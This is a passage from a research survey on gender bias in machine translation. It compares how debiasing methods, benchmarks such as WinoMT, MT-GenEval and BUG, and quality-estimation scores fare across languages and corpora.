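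The share score from *Assumed Identities*, (*p* − *r*) / *r*, does detect it. Women hold 96.5% of housekeeping jobs in the Basque figures, so the expected masculine share *r* is 0.035. The systems' average masculine score for housekeepers in Spanish was 23.4, so the masculine share *p* was 0.035 × (23.4 + 1), or about 85%. GPT-5 was among the systems closest to the local figure, and Claude Sonnet 4 and Elia were among the furthest. Nurse was the only occupation that several systems made mostly feminine.

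These scores can't be compared directly with those from another country. If women held 80% of housekeeping jobs, the same 85% share of masculine translations would score about 3.3 instead of 23.4. Some of the apparent bias was mistranslation. MADLAD-400, another open model, had a high feminine score for police officers because it often translated *ertzain* ("Basque police officer") as *la Ertzaintza*, the name of the police force.

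The second dataset, FLORES+Gender, tests translation into Basque, where the output usually has no gender to count. It contains 363 Spanish and 155 English sentences from real texts, each in a masculine and a feminine version. Murillo and colleagues used two automatic measures of similarity to a human translation to check whether the Basque translations were better for one version than the other.

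Most differences between masculine and feminine sentences were small and not statistically significant. When translating from Spanish, Batua did better on masculine sentences by both measures. From English, Claude Sonnet 4 and NLLB-200 scored slightly higher on feminine ones by one measure. The difference was clearer for the Spanish generic masculine, as in *los parisinos* for Parisians in general, which NLLB-200, Itzuli and Elia translated better than the feminine counterpart. So the strong masculine preference from Basque into Spanish largely disappears in the other direction. A method that fixed that preference would not necessarily affect the smaller differences from Spanish into Basque.

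### What more data would change

Murillo and colleagues' results help separate missing data from other causes of bias. Latxa is a family of models that adapts Meta's Llama 3.1 to Basque. For translation into Spanish, the correlation with the employment figures was 0.215 for the large Llama model and 0.409 for its Latxa counterpart. For the small models, it rose from 0.066 to 0.270. Adapting the models to Basque evidently helped them distinguish between occupations, but the Latxa models still favoured the masculine.

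Limited training data may also affect how strongly a system responds to debiasing. Staliūnaitė and colleagues applied the same hard-debiasing procedure to four language pairs, and masculine nouns fell by 8.41% in Ukrainian but only by 0.88% to 2.49% in the other three languages. They suspect that limited Ukrainian training data made that system less stable and easier to change. If so, the procedure might have a different effect on a better-trained Ukrainian system. With more examples of feminine job titles, byte-pair encoding should also split at least the more common ones into fewer pieces.

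More training data won't reveal the gender of a doctor whom a Turkish writer calls only *o*, though a longer passage about that doctor might. More Hindi data won't make the verb in *usne project poora kiya* agree with the woman who completed the project. A system might learn from more examples to choose another construction, but someone would then have to decide whether to accept less natural Hindi to keep her gender. Spanish grammar also makes the number of possible translations grow with the number of people in a sentence, and a larger training set won't change that.

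Where gender marking depends on social norms, more training data can help or hurt. A system trained on more Russian text should learn that, for a female doctor, people write *vrach* with a feminine verb and avoid *vrachikha*. More Turkish text would teach it to mention that a soccer player is female but leave a male player unmarked, because many people write that way. To make the system treat male and female players alike, developers have to train it against ordinary usage in Turkish while following ordinary usage in Russian.

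## Does a method that works on one corpus work on another?

Developers of a debiasing method fine-tune a system on one corpus and test it on another, so a good result can depend on either corpus. The method might need a particular kind of training text, or it might work only on sentences like those in the test.

### Learning from 388 sentences

Saunders and Byrne (2020), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem*, showed that a debiasing method can work with very little training text. They built systems for translating English into German, Spanish and Hebrew, and treated unbiased text as a domain to which the systems could be adapted, as a company might adapt a general system to legal documents. Developers usually do this by fine-tuning the system on a small sample from the new domain.

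Every sentence in the sample had the form "The [occupation] finished his work" or "The [occupation] finished her work". With 194 occupations, this made 388 sentences. A translation system drafted the translations, and the researchers checked them by hand.

They also tried swapping the gendered English words in real training sentences, for example changing "he" to "she", and had the original system translate the swapped sentences. They then fine-tuned on the real and swapped sentences together. The table gives BLEU on general text and accuracy on WinoMT.

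| System | German: BLEU | German: accuracy | Spanish: BLEU | Spanish: accuracy | Hebrew: BLEU | Hebrew: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 42.7 | 60.1% | 27.8 | 49.6% | 23.8 | 51.3% |
| Real and swapped sentences | 42.5 | 64.0% | 27.7 | 52.8% | 23.8 | 48.3% |
| 388 sentences, stopped early | 40.8 | 78.3% | 26.7 | 68.6% | 22.9 | 65.7% |
| 388 sentences, no WinoMT occupations | 40.6 | 71.2% | 26.5 | 64.1% | 23.1 | 56.5% |
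| 388 sentences, trained to the end | 36.5 | 85.3% | 25.3 | 72.4% | 22.5 | 72.6% |
| 388 sentences, with a penalty on forgetting | 42.2 | 74.2% | 27.2 | 67.8% | 23.3 | 65.2% |
| Original output, rescored | 42.5 | 81.7% | 27.7 | 68.4% | 23.6 | 63.8% |

Minutes of training on the hand-made sentences raised accuracy by 14 to 19 points in each language. Training on the swapped sentences raised it by 3 or 4 points in German and Spanish and lowered it by 3 in Hebrew, although German alone had 2.1 million training sentences with gendered words. The original system had translated the swapped sentences, so the translations probably contained its bias.

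Training on the hand-made sentences also lowered general translation quality. A system that trains on a narrow set of sentences loses some of what it learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The German system lost 1.9 BLEU points when training stopped early and 6.2 when it ran to the end.

Saunders and Byrne tried two remedies. One adds a penalty to the training error:

L′ = L + λ Σⱼ Fⱼ (θⱼ − θⱼᴮ)²

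Here L is the usual error on the 388 sentences, θⱼ is the current value of one of the system's parameters, and θⱼᴮ is its value in the original system. Fⱼ estimates how much the original system depended on that parameter, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Parameters that matter for general translation therefore stay near their old values, while the rest can change. The drop in BLEU shrank to about half a point in each language, and the system kept most of its gain in accuracy.

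The other remedy is rescoring, in which the fine-tuned system only picks the gender endings in the original system's translation. Since nothing else in the wording can change, Saunders and Byrne could use the system they had trained to the end, which had a poor BLEU score on its own, and lose at most 0.2 BLEU points. Rescoring kept 85% of that system's accuracy gain in German and 82% in Spanish, but only 58% in Hebrew. They attribute the smaller Hebrew gain to the weak original system, because rescoring can correct a word's ending only if the original system produced some form of that word.

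### Where the gain came from

A system could improve on WinoMT by learning vocabulary alone. If it has rarely seen the feminine of "plumber", the hand-made sentences supply it, and the system may have learned nothing about following pronouns. To check this, Saunders and Byrne removed every occupation that also appears in WinoMT from the hand-made set, which left 216 sentences, then added sentences such as "The tall woman finished her work" to bring it back up to 388.

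When the training sentences shared no occupations with the test, accuracy still rose in all three languages, so the systems hadn't just memorised job titles. But the gain shrank to 61% of its original size in German, 76% in Spanish and 36% in Hebrew. Some of the loss may reflect having fewer occupations to learn from. Even so, anyone who writes the training sentences with the test's occupations in mind will overestimate how well the method works on other occupations.

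The original training corpora contained 17.5 million sentence pairs for German, 10 million from United Nations documents for Spanish, and only 185,000 from TED talks for Hebrew. The United Nations text has 1.1 sentences containing masculine words for each one containing feminine words, against 2.4 in the German data, yet the Spanish system produced more than six masculine translations for every feminine one on WinoMT. The United Nations documents mention women mostly in phrases like "violence against women", not as engineers or doctors. As with the biographies of women that Costa-jussà and de Jorge used, the number of women in a corpus is a poor guide to what a system learns about their jobs.

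Rescoring also worked on output from commercial systems, whose training data Saunders and Byrne didn't know. For German, it raised SYSTRAN's score from 48.6% to 78.4% and Microsoft Translator's from 74.1% to 82.0%. The gap between the best and worst of the four commercial systems shrank from 25.5 points to 3.6. This is good evidence that the method doesn't depend much on the corpus used to train the original system.

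However, all of these gains are on WinoMT, which the 388 sentences closely resemble. Both consist of short English sentences in which a pronoun determines the gender of someone with an occupation. Stanovsky and colleagues had warned that their test would probably be easy to overfit. Saunders and Byrne also measured BLEU on general test sets of real text, but gender errors hardly affect BLEU scores. Saunders and Byrne's experiments don't show whether the method helps with adjectives in a talk, or with a person whose pronoun appears two sentences earlier.

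### Four test sets and what they can detect

Researchers have built several test sets from natural text. MuST-SHE, from *Gender in Danger?*, contains about a thousand sentences from TED talks for each language pair. Each sentence has a correct human translation and a copy of that translation with the gender-marked words switched to the opposite gender, so researchers can measure how much closer a system's output is to the correct translation than to the altered copy.

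*MT-GenEval* (Currey, Nădejde and colleagues, 2022) is another test set, made of Wikipedia sentences that translators put into eight languages. One part has 600 sentences with a gender cue, such as "Many of her short stories have been broadcast on BBC Radio 4", each paired with a version about the other gender. Another part has 1,100 sentences with no cue of their own, where an earlier sentence shows the gender.

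BUG is the largest of the four. Levy, Lazar and Stanovsky (2021), in *Collecting a Large-Scale Gender Bias Dataset for Coreference Resolution and Machine Translation*, built it by searching Wikipedia and medical research papers for 14 grammatical patterns that link an occupation to a pronoun, and found about 108,000 sentences.

| Test set | Text | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
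| WinoMT | Template sentences | Ignored pronouns and stereotyping by occupation | Gender in adjectives and verbs, and general quality |
| MuST-SHE | TED talks | Wrong forms in many kinds of word, for the speaker or for someone else | Stereotyping |
| MT-GenEval | Wikipedia | Worse translations of sentences about women, and failure to use an earlier sentence | Sentences about people of different genders |
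| BUG | Wikipedia and medical research | Stereotyping in long and varied sentences, and differences between domains | General quality, since it has no reference translations |

All four start from English, so none can replace a test like the one that Murillo and colleagues built for Basque.

Testing on natural text can reveal problems that templates miss. Currey and colleagues calculated BLEU separately for the masculine and feminine versions of the same sentences and found that three commercial systems scored between 6 and 15 points higher on the masculine versions in seven of the eight languages, with almost no gap in Arabic. Wrong endings account for only part of such a gap. One of their own systems translated "I wanted my father back" into German as roughly "I wanted my father", which is incomplete, but translated the same sentence about a mother as "I took care of my mother". Both translations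 have the right gender, so WinoMT would not have detected the difference, and a method that corrects endings would not have removed it.

Natural text is also harder to label correctly. People who checked a sample of BUG found that 85% of the labels were right. In "Hiei's captain ordered her crew to abandon ship", the search pattern linked "her" to the captain, but it may refer to the ship. A system can therefore lose points for a correct translation.

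MT-GenEval avoids many of these problems by leaving out first names and, in the part with paired versions, any sentence that mentions people of different genders, because the gender couldn't otherwise be swapped cleanly. But those are the sentences in which gender tags spread from one person to another in the WinoMT experiments by Saunders and colleagues.

### The same output, different scores

Test sets can also differ in what they count as correct. Suppose a system translates "As a journalist, she covered three wars" as *Como periodista, cubrió tres guerras*. This is good Spanish and doesn't mark the journalist's gender. WinoMT's procedure would look for the gender of *periodista*, find none and record an error. MT-GenEval counts a translation as wrong only if it contains a word that appears only in the wrong-gender reference, so it would count this one as correct. Under a stricter rule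 that also requires a word of the right gender, the translation would be neither correct nor incorrect.

The choice of rule can change a score by a lot. In *Does Context Help Mitigate Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation?*, Gete and Etchegoyhen applied the stricter rule to the part of MT-GenEval whose sentences have no gender cue of their own. Their English-German system, working one sentence at a time, had the right gender in 38.0% of translations and the wrong one in 36.2%. The remaining quarter had no word that revealed the gender. Under MT-GenEval's own rule, those translations would also count as correct, raising the score to 63.8%.

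Scores also depend on the gender balance of the test set. In BUG, 76% of the sentences have masculine pronouns, because it reflects what people write. A system that translated everyone as masculine would therefore get about 76% right on BUG, but only 47% on WinoMT. Levy and colleagues tested three open systems in eight languages, and only five of the 24 combinations did better than 76%. They also published a balanced subset of BUG, on which such a system would get no more than 50%.

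### When the ranking changes

A change of test matters most when it changes which method looks better. Currey and colleagues trained four systems for each of three languages: an ordinary system, one with added training examples that included neighbouring sentences so that it could use textual context, one with extra examples from gender-filtered self-training, and one with both additions. In gender-filtered self-training, a system translates additional text and developers keep a gender-balanced selection for further training. The table gives accuracy on the two parts of MT-GenEval.

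| System | Cue in an earlier sentence: German | French | Russian | Cue in the same sentence: German | French | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.7% | 66.1% | 62.5% | 71.0% | 63.0% | 79.7% |
| With context | 73.6% | 69.3% | 65.0% | 71.0% | 63.0% | 80.7% |
| With gender-filtered text | 65.5% | 65.9% | 61.7% | 70.3% | 72.0% | 87.0% |
| With both | 77.1% | 68.8% | 68.1% | 76.0% | 75.3% | 91.0% |

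For French and Russian, training on gender-filtered text worked clearly better than using context when the gender cue was in the same sentence, and clearly worse when it was in an earlier one. Both parts of the test come from Wikipedia, so the ranking of two methods can reverse even on text from the same website. This happens because a system that reads one sentence at a time can't use a cue in another sentence, however balanced its training text is.

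Gender-filtered text even lowered the scores slightly when the cue was in an earlier sentence. Currey and colleagues suggest this might be an improvement. The ordinary system scored above 50% on sentences with no cue, perhaps because it guessed gender from other words associated with men or women. A less stereotyped system would guess this way less often. But the scoring rule probably explains part of the margin above 50%, because it counts translations without a visible gender as correct.

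Combining the two methods gave the best result in five of the six columns, which supports the view that they solve different problems.

Rankings don't always change between tests. *The power of Prompts* (Sant, Escolano and colleagues, 2024) compared small LLMs that had no instruction training with dedicated translation systems, from English into Catalan and Spanish. The LLMs were generally more biased on WinoMT, which uses template sentences, and on two tests that use natural sentences, MuST-SHE and the hand-checked part of BUG. These models are now outdated, but the comparison shows that template and natural tests can agree on a broad difference between types of system. A smaller difference between two debiasing methods is less likely to hold on a different test.

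### Context from the wrong kind of text

Giving a system the preceding sentence might reduce bias, since that sentence may contain the missing gender cue. Gete and Etchegoyhen tested this on the MT-GenEval sentences that have a cue in the preceding sentence. They compared a system that translates one sentence at a time with one that also receives the preceding sentence. They scored each system by checking whether it assigned a higher probability to the masculine or the feminine human translation.

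For German, the share of correct choices for women rose from 16.4% to 47.1%, while the share for men stayed at about 92%. So context did reduce the masculine default. But the improvement depended on the job:

| Women in | German: no context | German: context | French: no context | French: context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypically feminine jobs | 17.3% | 56.0% | 21.3% | 49.3% |
| Stereotypically masculine jobs | 18.0% | 40.0% | 8.7% | 30.9% |

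In German, the system without context performed almost equally well for women in the two groups of jobs. With context, it performed 16 points better for women in feminine jobs. In French, the gap grew from 12.6 to 18.5 points with context. Context therefore reduced one bias but strengthened stereotyping.

Their other experiment used Basque-Spanish sentences from parliamentary speeches. Although the preceding sentence didn't reveal the person's gender, adding it lowered the share of correct choices for women from 10% to 2% and raised it for men from 90% to 98%. Gete and Etchegoyhen suspected that the extra sentence identified the text as political, a domain where the training data strongly favour masculine forms.

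To check, they gave the system the same parliamentary sentences after a sentence from a TED talk instead. The figure for women rose back to 12%. The language pair, the system and the sentences to be translated were the same, so the difference came from the domain of one uninformative sentence. This is the clearest evidence here that a corpus can turn a helpful method into a harmful one. It comes from one fairly old design that reads a single extra sentence, and a large current model that reads whole documents might behave differently.

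To avoid the problem by using context only when it helps, developers need a way to detect whether the earlier sentence contains a cue. Many sentences in ordinary documents contain no cue.

### Scores for word representations

Some researchers test a debiasing method without running any application. They measure bias directly in the numbers that represent words, on the assumption that less bias there means less bias in use. The most common measure is the Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT. For a word w, it computes

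s(w) = average similarity of w to career words − average similarity of w to family words

and then checks whether words for men score higher than words for women. A large difference means that the representations associate men with careers and women with families.

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested this assumption on hundreds of models. They raised and lowered the bias in sets of word representations, either by rebalancing the training text or by moving the representations after training. For each set, they computed WEAT and measured bias in an application that used the representations. The applications were coreference resolution, which works out whom a pronoun refers to, and hate speech detection in English and Spanish.

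No relationship between WEAT scores and bias in use held across all the tasks, languages and types of representation tested. The clearest positive correlation was in coreference resolution, where the test sentences and WEAT both concern common occupations, but it appeared with only one of the two kinds of representation. In some conditions the correlation was negative, meaning that a better WEAT score went with more bias in use.

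Whether bias measured in word representations correlates with bias in an application may depend on how closely the two measurements match. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeats the comparison with WEAT word lists taken from the application tests. The correlation with bias in coreference resolution became moderate to high, but there was still little or none for hate speech. In *Choose Your Lenses* (2022), a strong correlation disappeared when the two measurements used different datasets, and the score for representations then explained only 2.5% of the variation in the application score.

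None of these experiments involved translation. The closest evidence from translation is the work on OPUS-MT, where the benefit of editing word representations varied with the target language. A developer who wants to know whether a method reduces bias in translated contracts should therefore test it by translating contracts.

### Quality scores that bring the bias back

A corpus can also undo the effect of a debiasing method that has worked. Developers now use automatic scores to choose sentence pairs for training and to choose which of several translations to output. Many of these scores come from quality estimation, in which a model rates a translation against its source text, without a human reference.

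*Watching the Watchers* (Zaranis, Attanasio and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 such models on pairs of human translations that differed only in gender. When the English didn't reveal the person's gender, most models rated the masculine version higher in most languages, and most rated gender-neutral translations below gendered ones. When the English contained a gender cue, most models were more likely to choose the wrong gender for women than for men.

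A model can pass one of these checks without handling gender correctly. The small LLM Mistral 7B seemed almost unbiased on ambiguous sentences because it mostly failed to distinguish gender at all. When an earlier sentence revealed the gender, it gave the correct and incorrect translations the same score 85% of the time.

Routine cleaning can remove part of the gender balance from a carefully balanced corpus. With one leading model, CometKiwi 23 XXL, a typical cut-off score of 0.8 kept 75% of masculine Italian translations but only 63% of the equivalent feminine ones. If a corpus started with equal numbers of each, feminine translations would make up about 46% of what remained (63 / (75 + 63)).

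Zaranis and colleagues also had the translation LLM TowerInstruct produce 50 candidates for each ambiguous sentence and a quality model choose among them. They counted how often the final translations contained words found only in the feminine or only in the masculine reference. Without selection, masculine matches led by 45.7 points. Selection by CometKiwi 22 increased this lead to 46.8, while selection by CometKiwi 23 XXL reduced it to 43.5. Overall quality rose in both cases.

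These changes are small, and their direction is surprising because CometKiwi 23 XXL had favoured the masculine more strongly than CometKiwi 22 in the direct comparison of masculine and feminine translations. As with WEAT, the score on an isolated test didn't predict the effect in use. This may be because TowerInstruct's candidates differ in many ways besides gender, so a preference for the masculine determines only some of the choices.

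Selection could also affect Saunders and Byrne's rescoring method. Their fine-tuned system chooses the gender, but a general quality model that then chose among several finished translations could restore the masculine form.

### Repairing the scores

Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *FairQE*, tried to fix the scores themselves. An LLM first checks whether the source sentence has a gender cue, and then writes versions of the translation in other genders. An ordinary quality model scores all the versions, and the LLM separately judges the translation with instructions to disregard unjustified gender differences. The final score is

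final = w × (LLM's score) + (1 − w) × (ordinary score), with w = B / (1 + B)

where B measures how biased the ordinary model seems to be on this sentence. For an ambiguous source, it is five times the gap between the highest and lowest scores among the versions. If the masculine version gets 0.84 and the feminine 0.80, B is 5 × 0.04 = 0.2 and w is 0.17, so the LLM has one sixth of the weight. If all versions get the same score, w is zero and the ordinary score stands.

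FairQE brought scores for masculine and feminine translations closer together in all six languages tested. With CometKiwi 22 as the ordinary model, the ratio of feminine to masculine scores in Italian rose from 0.979 to 0.992, where 1 means equal treatment. When the source had a gender cue, FairQE chose the right gender more often, and its accuracy in Hindi rose from 55.3% to 74.0%. It also agreed better with human quality ratings, although Jang and colleagues tested this only for English to German.

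Neutral translations still scored lower than gendered ones, even where the English left the person's gender open. With a different quality model, accuracy on Arabic sentences with a gender cue rose from 34.1% to only 56.0%, little better than guessing. The main experiments measure scores, not the results of using them to filter a corpus or select translations. The work of Zaranis and colleagues suggests that these uses need to be tested separately.

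### Would better benchmarks solve the problem?

Someone could reply that all this is a reason to build better test sets and only weak evidence about methods. With one large benchmark covering natural and template sentences, many domains and several source languages, all scored consistently, researchers could see which methods work widely and stop arguing about the rest. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues similarly recommend more test data that measures bias in real applications.

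The reply is right about much of the uncertainty. Saunders and Byrne's method may work well on TED talks, and a benchmark of this kind would show whether it does. Better tests have already changed conclusions. Without the job categories in MT-GenEval, Gete and Etchegoyhen could have reported only that context reduces bias.

A benchmark would reveal the other failures but not fix them. A system that translates one sentence at a time will still miss a cue in the previous sentence, and a system that reads context will still use more masculine forms in a parliamentary debate if it learned to from its training data. Developers would have to solve these problems separately or find a method that handles both.

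Even a good benchmark can go out of date once it is public, because people can train on it or on text like it. Levy and colleagues fine-tuned a coreference system on the anti-stereotypical sentences in BUG, which cut its stereotype gap on the hand-checked sentences from 6.0 to 2.9 points. But those test sentences came from the same search patterns as the training sentences, so the result doesn't show that the improvement would carry over to other text. Currey and colleagues took their test sentences from Wikipedia, and they point out that commercial systems may have been trained on it. To measure transfer between corpora, researchers would have to keep some domains out of both training and development, and replace those domains from time to time.

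Benchmark designers also have to decide whether *Como periodista, cubrió tres guerras*, which doesn't show the journalist's gender, should count as correct when the English says "she". One user may be content with fluent Spanish, while another may need the translation to show that the journalist is a woman. A method tuned for one will lose points on a test designed for the other.

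## Which methods have generalised furthest?

Several debiasing methods have worked far beyond the case their developers started with, and they are the best evidence against the claim that no single method is likely to work everywhere. Fine-tuning on Saunders and Byrne's 388 sentences raised WinoMT accuracy in German, Spanish and Hebrew. Other methods have reached more languages, and one of them reduced two kinds of error at once, even in languages its developers had left out of training.

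### Google's masculine and feminine alternatives

Google Translate used to give one translation per query. Kuczmarski (2018), in *Reducing gender bias in Google Translate*, explained that its choices leaned masculine for words like "strong" and "doctor" and feminine for "nurse" and "beautiful". When Google began to show both versions in December 2018, it used two separate mechanisms. For single English words, engineers added gender labels to the dictionary. For Turkish phrases and sentences they built a pipeline, which Johnson (2018), in *Providing Gender-Specific Translations in Google Translate*, describes in three steps:

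1. A classifier decided whether the Turkish was gender-neutral. A list of pronouns wasn't enough, because Turkish can leave the pronoun out. *Biliyor mu?* means either "Does he know?" or "Does she know?". Google trained the classifier on thousands of examples that people had labelled.
2. For a neutral query, the translation model wrote a feminine version, a masculine version and a default version. A marker at the start of the sentence told the model which gender to use, and it complied 99% of the time.
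3. A filter showed the two gendered versions only if they differed in nothing but gender. If one had "really" where the other had "actually", the user saw only the default.

About 10% of Turkish queries could be translated with either gender, and Google's pipeline showed both versions for only around 60% of those. Google had more trouble when it extended the pipeline to English-to-Spanish translation. *A Scalable Approach to Reducing Gender Bias in Google Translate* (Johnson, 2020) reports that the system missed up to 40% of eligible queries because the two translations, generated independently, often differed in wording as well as gender. Each new source language also needed its own classifier and labelled data.

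The replacement, announced in April 2020, translates the query once. If a neutral source has produced a gendered translation, a rewriter changes the gender, for example turning "She is a doctor" into "He is a doctor", and a final check confirms that nothing else changed. To train the rewriter, Google used a program to swap the pronouns in a large amount of ordinary text. When a swap had two possible results, as when "her" could become "him" or "his", a language model trained on millions of English sentences picked the more plausible one.

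Google measured "bias reduction", the relative fall in the share of translations that choose a gender the source doesn't specify. A fall from 90% to 45%, for example, is a 50% reduction. The rewriter reduced bias by at least 90% from Hungarian, Finnish and Persian into English. From Turkish it reduced bias by 95%, compared with 60% for the old pipeline. When the system showed both gendered versions, it was right to do so 97% of the time.

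This is a strong result for a general method, because one design handled source languages from three unrelated families and, on Turkish, beat the special-purpose pipeline Google had built for that language.

The rewriter could do this because it edits only English, where changing a person's gender mostly means changing a few pronouns. Google's English-to-Spanish alternatives, released at the same time, still used the three-step approach. Swapping pronouns in Spanish text wouldn't produce training examples for a Spanish rewriter, because nouns, articles and adjectives have to change too.

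The bias reduction score also covers only sentences that don't specify gender, so a system could score perfectly and still ignore "she" wherever it appears in the source. *A Dataset for Studying Gender Bias in Translation* (Stella, 2021) treats gender cues in neighbouring sentences as a separate research problem.

According to Google's current help page, Google Translate gives feminine and masculine versions of single words in several languages, and of short phrases and sentences in fewer. The 2018 posts mentioned plans for non-binary gender, but the help page lists only these two forms. In February 2026 Google Translate added alternative translations written by Gemini, Google's LLM, with explanations of when to use each. Sheets (2026), in *Get more context and understand translations more deeply with new AI-powered updates*, presents them as help with idioms and tone and doesn't mention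 gender.

Showing a feminine and a masculine translation works best when a sentence mentions one person. Turkish *O onu seviyor* ("he or she loves him or her") has four English translations, and Vanmassenhove and Monti's realistic sentences could have more than ten. This may be why Google Translate still wrote "He is a doctor. She is a nurse" when Savoldi and colleagues tested it in February 2025, although it had offered alternative translations from Finnish since 2020. Swapping both pronouns would give a female doctor and a male nurse, but not two women or two men.

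### Learning from the system's own correct translations

A rewriter can't make a translation system follow a gender cue, because it only edits the system's finished output. Gender-filtered self-training changes the system itself. In *Improving Gender Translation Accuracy with Filtered Self-Training*, Choubey, Currey and colleagues (2021) began by observing that training sentences referring only to men outnumbered those referring only to women by at least 2.6 to 1 in all five of their language pairs.

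In one method, researchers trained an ordinary system, then searched untranslated English text for sentences with a feminine pronoun and no masculine pronouns or words such as "brother". The system translated these sentences, and a grammar program removed every translation that contained a masculine word. For example, it removed a German translation about a woman "using her phone" on a flight because it contained *er* ("he") and *sein* ("his"). The researchers did the same for men, cut the larger set to the size of the smaller, added both sets to the original data and trained again from scratch.

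The last column below gives the share of men translated correctly minus the share of women translated correctly, in points.

| From English into | Original sentence pairs | Feminine pairs added | WinoMT accuracy | Gap between men and women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 5.2 million | 428,000 | 75.5% → 85.4% | 18.8 → −0.3 |
| French | 35.7 million | 150,000 | 66.2% → 71.0% | 13.3 → 10.2 |
| Hebrew | 180,000 | 29,000 | 47.5% → 48.6% | 30.9 → 31.6 |
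| Italian | 161,000 | 81,000 | 38.8% → 50.0% | 50.9 → 41.3 |
| Russian | 1.6 million | 184,000 | 34.1% → 39.0% | 46.6 → 47.8 |

Accuracy rose in every language, and BLEU never fell by more than 0.3. The gain came from the gender filter, since adding filtered sentences raised average accuracy from 52.4% to 58.8%, while adding the same number of randomly chosen sentences raised it only to 52.7%. Adding only feminine sentences worked almost as well as adding the balanced set, while adding only masculine sentences changed little. This fits the view that a shortage of feminine examples was a large part of the problem.

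Few methods have such a consistent record across languages, but the size of the gain varied a lot. It was only about one point in Hebrew, and the gap between men and women did not shrink in Hebrew or Russian. The method can only learn from sentences that the original system already translates correctly, and in Hebrew fewer than 2% of the selected feminine sentences passed the filter. The filter also rejects correct translations. For example, it rejects "She had her share of sorrows" because the German word for "share" is masculine. In a small German sample, it let no wrong translations through but discarded about nine in ten of the sentences, all of which were correct.

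Human evaluators confirmed the gains in German (79% to 93% correct) and Italian (50% to 65%) but found no improvement in Russian (80% before, 79% after). Their Russian figures are also far higher than the automatic score of 34.1%, so the gain in that score is weak evidence of improvement.

Choubey and colleagues also tested their method on MuST-SHE, the test set of TED talks. Accuracy on feminine words rose from 32.5% to 41.9% in Italian and from 57.5% to 60.9% in French, but accuracy on masculine words fell by 1.2 points in French. The method therefore transferred from templates to natural text, at least in these two languages. However, they designed it for sentences that contain a gender cue, and Currey and colleagues later found that it slightly lowered scores when the cue was in an earlier sentence.

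### A method that needs no special data

Fleisig and Fellbaum (2022), in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Machine Translation through Adversarial Learning*, aimed for a method that would suit almost any model. While they fine-tuned a translation model, a second model, the adversary, tried to work out gender information from the first model's internal representation of each sentence. They adjusted the translation model in the direction opposite to

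∇L_P − proj(∇L_P) − α∇L_A

Here ∇L_P is the direction that most increases the translation error, and ∇L_A is the direction that most increases the adversary's error. The middle term, proj(∇L_P), is the part of ∇L_P that lies along ∇L_A. Subtracting it stops an improvement in translation from also helping the adversary. The last term makes the adversary's guesses worse, and α sets its strength.

Fleisig and Fellbaum's method reduced the masculine-feminine gap on WinoMT from 18.8 to 2.7 in French and from 27.5 to 2.4 in German, and raised accuracy by 11 points in French and 19 in German. The stereotype gap narrowed in French, from 15.3 to 9.0, but widened in German, from 1.5 to 7.3. When they tried Czech with about a tenth of the data, translation quality suffered, and they concluded that the method would need more extensive changes where data are scarce. The method seems to need plenty of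 text, though it did not depend on a particular model design.

### Languages the developers held back

Most papers test a method on the languages used to train it, but *Translate With Care* (Zahraei and Emami, 2025) held some languages out of training. Its dataset has 3,950 items for translating into English from six languages without gendered pronouns (Persian, Turkish, Indonesian, Finnish, Estonian and Azerbaijani). Each item mentions a man and a woman, followed by a pronoun that could refer to either.

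In about 40% of Zahraei and Emami's items, the context shows which pronoun is correct. One item reads "My uncle is an astronaut and my aunt is a chef", followed by a sentence about someone preparing meals in zero gravity. The correct pronoun is "he", but GPT-4 and Google Translate both wrote "she". The other items are ambiguous, such as a Turkish sentence about the rivals Sally and Adam, one of whom runs faster. For these, Zahraei and Emami accept only "one".

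One study fine-tuned mBART-50, an open multilingual translation model, on 1,810 items, which were expanded to 5,430 by changing word order and punctuation. The training items all used personal names. Of the 1,914 test items, 1,174 used titles and family or social roles instead, such as "duke" and "duchess", and people wrote another 514 from scratch. Estonian and Azerbaijani appeared only in the test. The paper is inconsistent about whether Finnish was in the training data. A second version of the model was trained only on Indonesian. The table gives overall accuracy in percent.

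| Source language | Original mBART-50 | Trained on several languages | Trained on Indonesian only | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 20.7 | 89.5 | 89.5 | 37.2 |
| Persian | 18.2 | 89.9 | 80.8 | 35.2 |
| Turkish | 12.5 | 85.8 | 73.2 | 33.8 |
| Finnish | 15.9 | 89.3 | 85.8 | 37.3 |
| Estonian (held back) | 16.5 | 89.5 | 75.9 | 36.8 |
| Azerbaijani (held back) | 17.1 | 81.7 | 64.5 | 32.3 |

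The model trained on several languages averaged 87.6%, compared with 22.8% for Google Translate. It did as well on Estonian, which was not in its fine-tuning data, as on Persian and Indonesian. Training on Indonesian alone generalised to five languages unrelated to Indonesian.

The method also worked on two different problems. On items where stereotypes could sway the choice, mBART-50 went from almost no correct answers to 93%. On items that require reasoning, its average rose from 42% to 79%. This is strong evidence against this report's claim, because one short round of training both reduced unjustified guesses and improved the use of context, in languages and with kinds of noun that were not in the training data.

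The fine-tuned model's lead is less impressive as translation. GPT-4 did better on the reasoning items, at about 88%, so the lead comes entirely from the items open to stereotyping, where the fine-tuned model had learned to write "one" and the other systems had not. The scoring counts "they" as wrong, but accepting it wouldn't close the gap, because GPT-4 wrote "one" or "they" in only about 17% of these items and "he" in 62%. The version of GPT-4 tested dates from 2023 and has long been superseded.

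"One runs faster" is acceptable English only because the previous sentence has introduced two people. Every test item has that form, so the test doesn't show how the model would translate *O bir doktor* ("he or she is a doctor"), for which "One is a doctor" would be a poor translation. General quality also fell, with COMET scores on a general multilingual test set dropping in all six languages, in Persian from −0.14 to −0.35. The method is therefore not general in the sense used here, which requires leaving ordinary translation intact.

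### Debiasing across languages in language models

Outside translation, researchers have tried to debias language models in one language and thereby reduce bias in others. They often use CrowS-Pairs, a set of sentence pairs in which one sentence is more stereotypical than the other, such as "Greg was a successful marijuana entrepreneur" and the same sentence about Cynthia. An unbiased model would assign a higher probability to the stereotypical sentence in half of the pairs, and the bias score is how far the model's actual percentage is from 50%.

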